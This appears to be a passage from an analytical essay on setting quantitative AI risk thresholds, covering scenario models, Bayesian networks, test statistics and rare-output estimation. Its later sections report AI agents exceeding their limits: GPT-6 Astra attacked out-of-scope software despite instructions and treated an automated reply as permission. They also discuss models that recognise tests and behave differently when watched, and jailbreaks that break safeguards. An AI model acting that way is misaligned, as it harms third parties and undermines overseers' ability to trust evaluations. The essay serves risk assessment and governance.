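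In the remaining two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage, AI appeared to *reduce* the expected damage. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the reduction seems to come from how the study calculates the average of a quantity, which is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the baseline runs from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, the average is 23.5. If a simulated expert leaves the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the average falls to 10 and the expected damage more than halves.

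The study also assumes that safeguards don't limit attackers' access to the AI system's abilities, and it doesn't model how defenders might respond. Both choices probably make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues say they could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A regulator would need this factor, because otherwise a developer couldn't comply with a limit by improving its safeguards. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

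### How errors multiply along a chain

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often criminals will use AI to cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single attack. An analyst expects 20 attempts a year and assigns invented probabilities to four steps:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The group gets a capable model to help despite its safeguards | 50% |
| It builds a working attack | 20% |
| It gets into the target's systems | 10% |
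| The damage exceeds $1 billion | 5% |

Multiplying these gives a 0.05% chance of success per attempt, so 20 attempts a year lead to one such attack per 100 years.

If all five inputs, including the number of attempts, should be 50% higher, the attack is 1.5⁵ = 7.6 times as frequent as estimated, or once in 13 years. An error of 50% is modest for a guess of this kind. If the inputs are too high by the same factor, the attack happens once in 760 years. When the errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the final estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. But an analyst who underestimates AI at one step will probably underestimate it at the others too.

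Whether this much uncertainty matters depends on where the limit is. If the regulator tolerates one attack per 1,000 years, the developer is over the limit even at the most favourable estimate of one per 760 years. If the regulator tolerates one per 50 years, the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the developer is over the limit.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Suppose that skilled groups make a tenth of the attempts and succeed at the last three steps 80%, 55% and 32% of the time, while everyone else succeeds about 13%, 5% and 2% of the time. The averages over all groups are still 20%, 10% and 5%. But a skilled group completes all three steps in 14% of attempts, so the attack happens about once in seven years instead of once in 100. The average over all groups is wrong for the last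 step because most groups that reach it are skilled.

SaferAI's cyber study deals with this by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed *given* that the attackers have completed the one before. This is the right question, but it is harder to answer because the expert has to imagine what sort of group would have got that far.

Steps are also linked because they depend on the same AI model. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is good at creating malware is also likely to be good at evading detection. They say that most current risk models still assume independent parameters, and that this is rarely justified. Modelling the links takes a lot of work, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. An analyst may have no data on how the parameters in any pair are related.

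### Bayesian networks and the phishing case

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, recommends representing such links with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of variables connected by arrows. Each variable, or node, has a set of possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second node's states. SaferAI's cyber models are also simple Bayesian networks, but the Berkeley researchers want to include factors beyond the steps of a single attack, such as how easy a model is to obtain and how well defences work.

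The white paper illustrates the idea with phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that appears to come from someone the victim trusts. Its example network includes nodes for how well AI writes and how well technical filters work, and it ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. The paper doesn't give probabilities for these nodes, but it cites an experiment in which 54% of people clicked a link in personalised messages from a largely automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing.

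With a few invented numbers, these figures are enough for a small network. Suppose AI personalises 30% of the phishing emails sent to a company, and the company's filter lets through 40% of those and 10% of the ordinary ones. The chance that an employee clicks on a given phishing email is then

(0.3 × 0.4 × 0.54) + (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.12) = 7.3%.

If new evidence shows that the share of AI-personalised emails has risen to 60%, the same calculation gives a 13.4% chance of a click. With the original 30% share, a better filter that lets through only 20% of the personalised emails would reduce the chance of a click to 4.1%. The company can also use the network to work backwards from a click. If an employee has clicked, the chance that AI personalised the email is 0.0648 ÷ 0.0732, or 89%, because those emails are more likely to get through and more persuasive.

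Analysts can update the conditional probabilities themselves as data arrives, for example by treating an expert's opinion as equivalent to a certain number of observations. They might count an expert's estimate of 40% as ten emails, four of which got through. If the company then observes that 18 of 90 such emails get through, the new estimate is 22 out of 100. The weight given to the expert has a large effect when there are few observations and hardly any when there are thousands. There are no observations of catastrophic attacks, so the estimate for those would stay at the expert's original figure.

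The phishing network is far from providing a usable threshold, because it ends at a click and would need many more nodes to reach a catastrophe. The white paper also acknowledges that there is no standard method for turning the results of model evaluations into probabilities. Its example threshold refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and someone would still have to decide what counts as one.

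If a node in the network depends on five others with four possible states each, an analyst has to fill in probabilities for 1,024 combinations of their states. A standard network also can't directly show attackers adapting to a filter while the filter's designers adapt to them, because its arrows can't form a loop.

### Estimates in bands

Another approach gives up on precise figures. Wisakanto and her co-authors published a framework for "probabilistic risk assessment for AI" in 2025 that places risks in bands, each covering one or more orders of magnitude. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, assessors combine a band for likelihood with a level of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. To estimate the likelihood, they use a much shorter chain than SaferAI's:

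P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

The framework also looks for dangers differently. SaferAI's analysts choose a few representative scenarios in advance, whereas Wisakanto's assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Wisakanto's assessors then trace paths from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system. This should make it harder to overlook a danger, although Murray and colleagues object that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

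Bands suit the quality of the evidence because experts who can't agree whether a probability is 2% or 5% may still agree that it lies between 1% and 10%. But even with only three probabilities in the formula, the uncertainty is large. If each could be anywhere within a tenfold band, their product could be anywhere within a thousandfold range. When a band includes the limit, it is also unclear whether the developer is complying. This would happen if the limit were one event per 500 years and the estimate ran from one per 1,000 years to one per 100. A cautious regulator could compare the limit with the top of the band, but developers with poor evidence would then have to meet a much stricter limit than the published one. That might be reasonable, because it would give them a reason to collect better evidence.

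### How far anyone can check the estimates

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, and as Jackson and colleagues observe, waiting for the data would defeat the purpose of the models. Analysts can still check some intermediate estimates. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage from ransomware tenfold and the damage stays the same, something in the model is wrong. Analysts can also test some inputs directly, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter misses. But a model that predicts ordinary ransomware attacks accurately could still be badly wrong about attacks that cost $1 billion.

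Even the data on ordinary attacks is poor. In the sources for the ransomware baseline, estimates of the average ransom payment range from about $550,000 to $2.7 million. The share of victims who pay is around 30% in two sources but 56% in a third, perhaps because the companies in that survey described their worst attack. The chance that an attempt succeeds is especially hard to estimate because criminals don't publish records of their failures.

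Like a reactor's fault tree, a scenario model covers only what its builders thought to include, so participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds. This is a serious problem for a threshold, because a regulator needs an upper bound to confirm that a developer is below the limit. If a model's scenarios cover half the real risk and add up to 60% of the limit, the real risk is 120% of the limit. SaferAI's method is least suited to new kinds of attack. If nobody has ever attempted an attack, its baseline frequency is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of help from AI still gives zero, so the analyst has to guess the new frequency without a baseline.

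Benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much AI helps real attackers. To work out which BountyBench tasks the best AI system could solve, the cyber study ranked 47 of them from easiest to hardest with the help of a language model. Among the systems the researchers had results for, the best had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved only two of those, along with three harder ones. Some other estimates are even less closely related to the benchmarks behind them. For lack of a better measure, the study used scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, to estimate how often victims would pay a ransom. The researchers admit that neither benchmark fits this step well.

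Experts then have to turn these scores into probabilities, and they often disagree. The nine human experts differed most about quantities, and their differences grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One estimate was a third of the baseline figure, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for every task, however difficult. Some experts consistently gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed, but others hardly did so at all.

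The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same language model with different instructions and probably share the same mistakes. They also sometimes said that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, which is inconsistent when the system can solve all the easier tasks too. Jackson and colleagues also worry that relying on AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI is circular, especially once those systems can recognise that someone is evaluating them. Their workshop considered using people with a good record of forecasting world events, but left open whether such forecasters can judge highly technical questions. Developers who choose their own experts also have an interest in low estimates.

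Jackson and colleagues suggest that analysts build several models with different assumptions and compare them. Models with different estimates of the total damage may still give the same result for which safeguard would prevent most of it. That would be enough for a company deciding what to work on first, but not for applying a threshold, which depends on the total.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

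Critics could reasonably say that this arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. Participants in the same workshop warned that adding detail to a model can give a "false sense of accuracy" when the data is poor. The ransomware baseline of $102 million a year looks precise, but with the study's own low and high estimates of the cost per attack, the same 128 attacks would cause $45 million or $243 million in damage. Once a regulator has written such a figure into a decision, people may forget how uncertain it was.

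The main argument for using uncertain numbers is that leaving them out doesn't remove the uncertainty. A company that decides a model gives "no meaningful uplift" to attackers has still implicitly judged how many people will try to misuse it, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. Murray and colleagues argue that words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong than numbers, so people learn less from their mistakes. Two experts who disagree about whether a risk is "high" may only be using the word differently, but they can identify a specific disagreement if one puts the chance of breaking into a network at 20% and the other at 70%.

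The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 is the usual precedent. A review for the NRC concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. But the study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors, both of which played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Breaking the problem into parts was useful even though the total was unreliable. The precedent is limited because nuclear engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed, and reactor designs, unlike AI systems, don't change every few months.

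The false-precision objection is therefore a good argument against reporting a single figure, but not against estimating the probability. An analyst who reports a rate between one catastrophe per 13 years and one per 760 years isn't claiming to know more than they do. If the analyst has reported that range honestly, it shows that a developer exceeds a limit of one per 1,000 years. If the limit falls inside the range, the regulator needs a rule, set in advance, for whether the developer or the public should bear the uncertainty.

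## Testing whether a failure rate is below the limit

A developer can measure some of the inputs to a scenario model directly, by running the system many times and counting failures. If the limit itself applies to such a failure, for example an agent's unauthorised actions per run, testing can show without expert guesswork whether the developer complies, provided the failure is fairly common. For very rare failures, the developer would need more tests than it could run, and every method that uses fewer relies on assumptions that are hard to check.

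### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes *n* test runs without a failure. If each run fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

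p ≈ 3/n.

The "rule of three" divides 3 by the number of clean runs, meaning test runs without a failure, when no run has failed. The result is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at that level of confidence. A hundred clean runs give a bound of about 3%. To show that an agent fails less than once in a million runs, a developer needs about 3 million clean runs. If one run fails, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the developer needs 4.7 million runs with no other failure. If the developer fixes the fault, the system has changed and the count should start again.

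Even a system whose failure rate is well below the limit may not pass this test. An agent that fails on average once in 3 million runs has a third of the failure rate allowed by a limit of one in a million, but only a 37% chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its failure rate would have to be almost 60 times lower than the limit. Showing that a system *exceeds* a limit is much easier. If an agent fails three times in 100 runs, its true rate is very unlikely to be as low as 1 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would fail three or more times in fewer than one in 6,000 such tests.

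### The problem of a billion hours

Under the rule of three, showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot demonstrate such rates for software. Engineers had hoped to avoid the problem by running several separately written programs side by side and multiplying their failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli argued that multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the programs fail independently, and that showing independence would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

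Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an observer starts by considering every failure rate equally plausible, then sees *t* hours without a failure. The weight on each rate λ becomes proportional to exp(−λt). Averaging the chance of no failure in the next *s* hours over these weights gives t/(t + s). After one year without a failure, the observer should therefore assign only a 50% chance to another failure-free year and a 9% chance to another ten.

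Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND did the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

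AI developers have one advantage over car makers because they can copy the system they are testing. A million copies of an agent would complete 3 billion hours of testing in 125 days. But the copies share flaws, so their failures may not be independent. Long runs are also expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a difficult hacking test cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. Three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million, and the developer would have to repeat them for its next model.

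### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system should need fewer tests than one who knows nothing about it. Ordinary Bayesian statistics combines the test results with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few people can honestly supply one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million. The assessor then fills in the rest of the prior in the most pessimistic way that fits this belief. The method builds on *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

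If the limit is one in a million, the worst case puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10 million and the other 10% just above the limit, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* million clean runs, the odds that the system meets the limit are

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × exp(0.9n).

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 830,000 clean runs, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, reaching 95% takes 3.3 million clean runs, so the method doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. The Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief that this system meets the limit, whereas the rule of three's 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would fail the test about 95% of the time.

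The reduction in testing therefore comes from the prior belief, which itself needs evidence. For a reactor's shutdown software, an assessor might point to a simple design, a mathematical proof of part of the code, or years of service by an earlier version. Nobody can yet inspect a large language model's design in this way, and a new model can behave worse than its predecessor. An assessor who claimed 90% confidence before testing would mostly be assuming what the tests are supposed to show.

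### Extrapolating from small tests

A prompt that fails to get dangerous instructions out of a model may still succeed on another attempt, because the model chooses its words partly at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls a prompt's chance of success its elicitation probability. Much of the danger often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. The paper therefore measures how the highest values in a small test grow with the number of prompts, and extends the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

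Suppose the best of 100 prompts succeeds once in 100 million attempts and the best of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 will succeed once in 100 attempts and the best of 100,000 once in ten. The logarithm of the probability then follows a power law in the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, gives some reason to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it. The researchers fit the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, so the forecast depends a lot on which prompts the test happens to include.

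The method was tested on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Each forecast used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the success rate of the most successful prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular sentence, because this is easy to compute, but a user could get the same information in many different words.

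Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million. The method also assumes that real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is unlikely if attackers adapt to the model.

### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Another approach, called importance sampling, makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and researchers alter a copy to do so once in ten, which is 100,000 times as often. In 1,000 samples from the copy, they find about 100 harmful answers. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a harmful answer, so together they add up to 0.001. Dividing by the 1,000 samples gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million. In practice, researchers weight each answer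 by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The estimate can be far too low if the original model can fail in a way that the copy rarely does.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied this to five small open models. Each model was asked 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, using its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. Over the 10,000 random attempts, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. Sampling from altered copies of the models matched these brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another language model, which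 sometimes makes mistakes, to judge which answers are harmful.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rarer events by training the altered copy to produce them, without needing an example to start from. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish separately. In one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy. But for events this rare in GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, 5% of estimates were typically wrong by more than a factor of about 16. A regulator who wanted a similar margin of safety would have to require an estimate no higher than one-sixteenth of the limit.

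Those studies hold the question fixed and let the answer vary. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead drew inputs at random and estimated how often a small model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular rare one. It tested two methods, searching for inputs that trigger the output and recombining parts of the model's internal activity to create synthetic cases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the searches often missed every trigger for the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. An estimate of zero is especially dangerous for a regulator, who could mistake a failed search for evidence that the model never produces the output.

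Parulekar and Liu developed a method that avoids many of the zeros and has less bias, but they tested it only on models with one to four layers and inputs made of unrelated tokens. The benchmark's "true" probabilities are also uncertain, because the 4.3 billion samples behind them contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event. That gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds on harmful behaviour, which seems right for all these methods. The methods can reveal a rare failure that ordinary testing would miss, but a low estimate isn't enough to prove compliance.

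### Why test rates may not carry over to use

The rule of three applies only to tasks like those in the test. Suppose the limit is one failure in a million runs, and the test leaves out a type of task that makes up 1% of real use. If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs of that task, those failures alone amount to one in 100,000 runs overall, ten times the limit, however many clean runs the developer collects on other tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also makes the general point that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

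Some clean runs also provide very little evidence. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed case, but two of the models often refused to do some of the work. A refusal doesn't show what the model would have done if it had accepted. If 40 of 100 clean runs are refusals, only 60 count towards the estimate, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 5% rather than 3%.

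A model that recognises tests creates a similar problem on a larger scale. If it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 300,000 of 3 million clean runs are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. The tester usually doesn't know which runs were informative, so there is no simple correction. If the model recognises every test, a clean record is no evidence of how it behaves in use.

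Users who search for failures can also make an average failure rate irrelevant. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions without trying to trick the model being tested. In one case, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from 1 in 200 billion, a figure too small to confirm by sampling, to about 1 in 670. A determined attacker can do better, since AISI has an automated method that breaks even the best-defended systems. For deliberate misuse, a regulator learns more from how much time and money skilled testers need to break the system than from its failure rate on a fixed list of prompts.

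Weak elicitation is a further problem in tests of what a model *can* do, because testers may not give the model the tools, instructions or computing power it needs to show its full ability. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of advanced systems depend on context, prompting and the tools connected to them. AISI found that raising its caps on computing power changed the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve. It also found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, so shortcuts may have inflated some scores.

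The same test can have errors in both directions. In the hacking test that cost $168 a run, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and the simulated company had no security staff. A network fault also gave the models a better starting position than intended. All of this made the attack easier than a real one. But Help Net Security also reports AISI's view that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. Two models succeeded in every completed run, but they wouldn't necessarily succeed against every real company, and the score alone isn't enough to work out how far below 100% their real success rate would be.

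### The GPT-6 Astra simulations

In September 2026, AISI published figures from a simulated security test that measured how often OpenAI's agents attacked software outside their assigned scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of runs. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that fits these percentages is 48, with attacks completed in 14 of Astra's runs and three of Sol's.

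With 48 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference between them is probably not due to chance. GPT-5.5 may be no safer than Sol in this test, even though its measured rate was zero, because the upper bound of its interval would be about 6%, almost the same as Sol's measured rate.

These figures are enough to show that Astra would exceed any sensible limit under the test conditions, but 29.2% is not an estimate of how often its runs end in an attack in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. If they caught 99% of attacks, the rate on the same tasks would fall to about 0.3%, but the simulation did not measure how many they catch. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes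 treated as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, though many people leave agents to work unattended.

According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could have raised the rate if the model thought its actions would harm nobody, or lowered it if the model thought someone was watching. From the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet during AISI's tests in July, so it would be unwise to dismiss the result as an artefact of the simulation.

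OpenAI says that in its own tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both this and AISI's finding can be true if the tests cover different tasks. Suppose Astra breaks a restriction in 0.1% of ordinary tasks and Sol in 0.5%, and that on security tasks they match AISI's rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. If security tasks make up 1% of use, Astra's overall rate is 0.39% and Sol's is 0.56%. If they make up 5%, Astra's rate rises to 1.6% and Sol's to 0.8%. Which model is safer depends on what people use it for, which neither test measures.

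To compare Astra with a limit on attacks per year, a regulator would therefore need at least this calculation:

attacks per year = relevant runs per year × attack rate per run × share of attacks that the safeguards miss.

AISI's figure is an estimate of the middle term for one kind of task. The number of relevant runs has to come from the developer's usage data, and the share of missed attacks has to come from separate tests with the safeguards on. The regulator would also need a scenario model to estimate the deaths or financial losses that attacks would cause.

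### Which limits testing can check

Testing alone works best when the failure is easy to recognise, the tests resemble real use and the limit is no stricter than about one in a million per run. AISI adds that a full assessment has to find new kinds of failure as well as those seen in earlier models, and counting known failures can't do that. The numbers of tests without a failure given below come from the rule of three.

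| Limit (invented examples) | Clean tests needed | Is testing enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter misses at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests of a specified kind | 3,000 varied requests | Yes, for requests like those in the test, but not for attackers who adapt |
| An agent acts without permission in at most 1 in 10,000 runs of a specified task | 30,000 runs | Yes, if the test matches real use and the model doesn't recognise it |
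| A chatbot gives a harmful answer to at most one in a million ordinary queries | 3 million answers | Yes, if the queries are representative and the judging is reliable |
| Agents cause at most one serious accident per billion agent-hours | 3 billion hours | Rarely. The developer would also need a model of how smaller failures lead to accidents |
| Attackers get past the safeguards at most once a year | No fixed number | No. The regulator also needs to estimate how many attackers there are and how hard they try |
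| The chance that someone steals the model's weights is at most 1% a year | 300 years without a theft | No. Staged break-ins can reveal weaknesses, but a risk model has to estimate how often thieves try |
| A model adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack | No feasible test of a whole attack | No. Trials can measure help with single steps, and a risk model has to combine them |
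| AI causes at most one catastrophe per 1,000 years | 3,000 years without one | No. The estimate depends almost entirely on a risk model |

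## Deciding what happens when the limit is crossed

An estimate above the limit improves safety only if someone acts on it. A usable rule therefore has to specify in advance the probability that triggers action, the action to be taken, and the condition for lifting it.

### Direct and indirect use

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to connect a limit to a decision. In direct use, a developer estimates the risk of the model it wants to train or release and compares the estimate with the limit. If the estimate is above the limit, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again. Most industries that have risk thresholds use them this way.

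In indirect use, a regulator or developer uses a risk model, before any particular AI model exists, to work out which capabilities would raise the risk above the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities become thresholds with required safeguards, and testers then only have to check whether a new model has any of the capabilities.

Indirect use saves a lot of work, since expert elicitation can take months and one round can serve many models. But the capability threshold becomes inaccurate if the assumptions behind it change. If the number of attackers doubles, a company using the threshold will keep approving models that the original limit would reject. Koessler and her co-authors therefore want companies to use both methods, so that a direct estimate can catch cases where a capability threshold is misplaced or outdated. They also found in 2024 that companies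 setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and gave less attention to how likely this was.

### Whether the number should decide

Koessler and her co-authors recommend that risk thresholds only inform decisions until risk estimates improve. Under this approach, a company's board would consider the estimate together with capability tests, the company's legal exposure and its competitors' plans. If the company learned that one of its capability thresholds allowed more risk than its limit, it might still keep that threshold because the capability is very beneficial or because it has good reasons to distrust the estimate.

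But a developer can give these two reasons for almost any model. By the time it has the estimate, it has paid for the training and may be racing a competitor to release. Koessler and her co-authors recognise that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and they list protection against this motivated reasoning as one of the main benefits of a threshold. Much of that protection is lost if the company can overrule the threshold, but a binding rule gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate.

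How far a probability estimate should determine the response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are too dangerous to release, and the estimates put 30% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones on the wrong side of the limit. The rule then catches seven dangerous models, misses three, and flags 27 safe ones, so about four in five alarms are false. If an alarm means a month of outside evaluation, this is probably tolerable. If it means a permanent ban, the rule would destroy a great deal of value to stop only seven of the 10 dangerous models.

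I think an estimate above the limit should automatically trigger a temporary response, such as a delay and an outside evaluation, and people should then decide what to do next and publish their reasons. This is closer to Koessler and colleagues' position than it may seem. One of their examples of merely "informing" a decision is a rule that the company must notify its board or regulator, who might have a veto. Under that rule, crossing the limit automatically gives the board or regulator a say in whether the model is released, without settling the decision.

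### Median, mean or upper percentile

A rule also has to name the statistic that the regulator compares with the limit. Suppose an analyst's median estimate for some catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the 95th percentile is 1 in 1,000. If the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the frequency follows a normal distribution, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. The standard deviation is therefore

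σ = ln(100) ÷ 1.645 = 2.8,

and the mean is

median × exp(σ²/2) = 50 × median,

or about 5 in 10,000. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the choice of statistic settles the outcome:

| Statistic | Estimate per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Passes, at a tenth of the limit |
| Mean | About 5 in 10,000 | Fails, at five times the limit |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | Fails, at ten times the limit |

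The median is a poor choice for catastrophes because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst half of the distribution is. It could stay the same even if the analyst discovered that the 95th percentile was 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000. The mean equals the expected number of catastrophes per year, which a regulator needs to compare harms or add up developers' shares of a total. However, the worst 5% of values account for almost 90% of the mean in this example, so the mean depends heavily on the cases the analyst knows least about.

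A limit on the 95th percentile penalizes developers for uncertainty. It isn't always the strictest option, because the mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than the 95th percentile when that percentile is more than about 220 times the median. Whether the limit applies to the mean or the 95th percentile, a developer can benefit from collecting evidence. If better data brought the 95th percentile down to 1 in 10,000 and left the median unchanged, the mean would fall to about 3 in 100,000 and the model would pass. I would use the mean for the main limit and a high percentile to decide when a developer must do more research before going ahead.

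### From a limit to a capability threshold

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* provides real numbers for the indirect route. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 of the best generalist forecasters estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated this risk again for 13 scenarios in which language models had acquired a particular capability. For some scenarios, they also estimated the effect of safeguards.

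In the following table, the limit of 0.5% a year is hypothetical:

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate | Compared with 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | Below |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a test of solving problems in virology experiments | 1.5% | Three times the limit |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% | 2.5 times the limit |
| The same influenza scenario with safeguards | 0.4% | Below |

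The safeguards in the last row are a ban on open weights for the most capable models, measures against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and laws requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. A regulator with this limit could therefore make these safeguards mandatory before AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus. The capability threshold should be somewhat lower than half, though, because the estimated risk would pass 0.5% before AI reached that level.

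In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, safeguards reduced the influenza scenario's 1.25% to 0.4%. The abstract gives the 0.4% after the 1.5%, which makes it look as if safeguards reduced the 1.5%. A regulator would need a separate estimate of how well the same safeguards work in the virology scenario.

These are also estimates of total risk from all human causes, so a regulator couldn't apply them to a single developer. The increase over the baseline is 0.95 percentage points without safeguards and 0.1 points with them. The increase with safeguards would only just meet a marginal risk limit of 0.1 points, and rounding could change the result. An AI company also can't pass a law on DNA orders, so the rule has to specify what a developer must do if no such law exists.

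Experts were wrong about the timing. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but by April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. A regulator who planned to have safeguards ready by 2030 would have been five years late.

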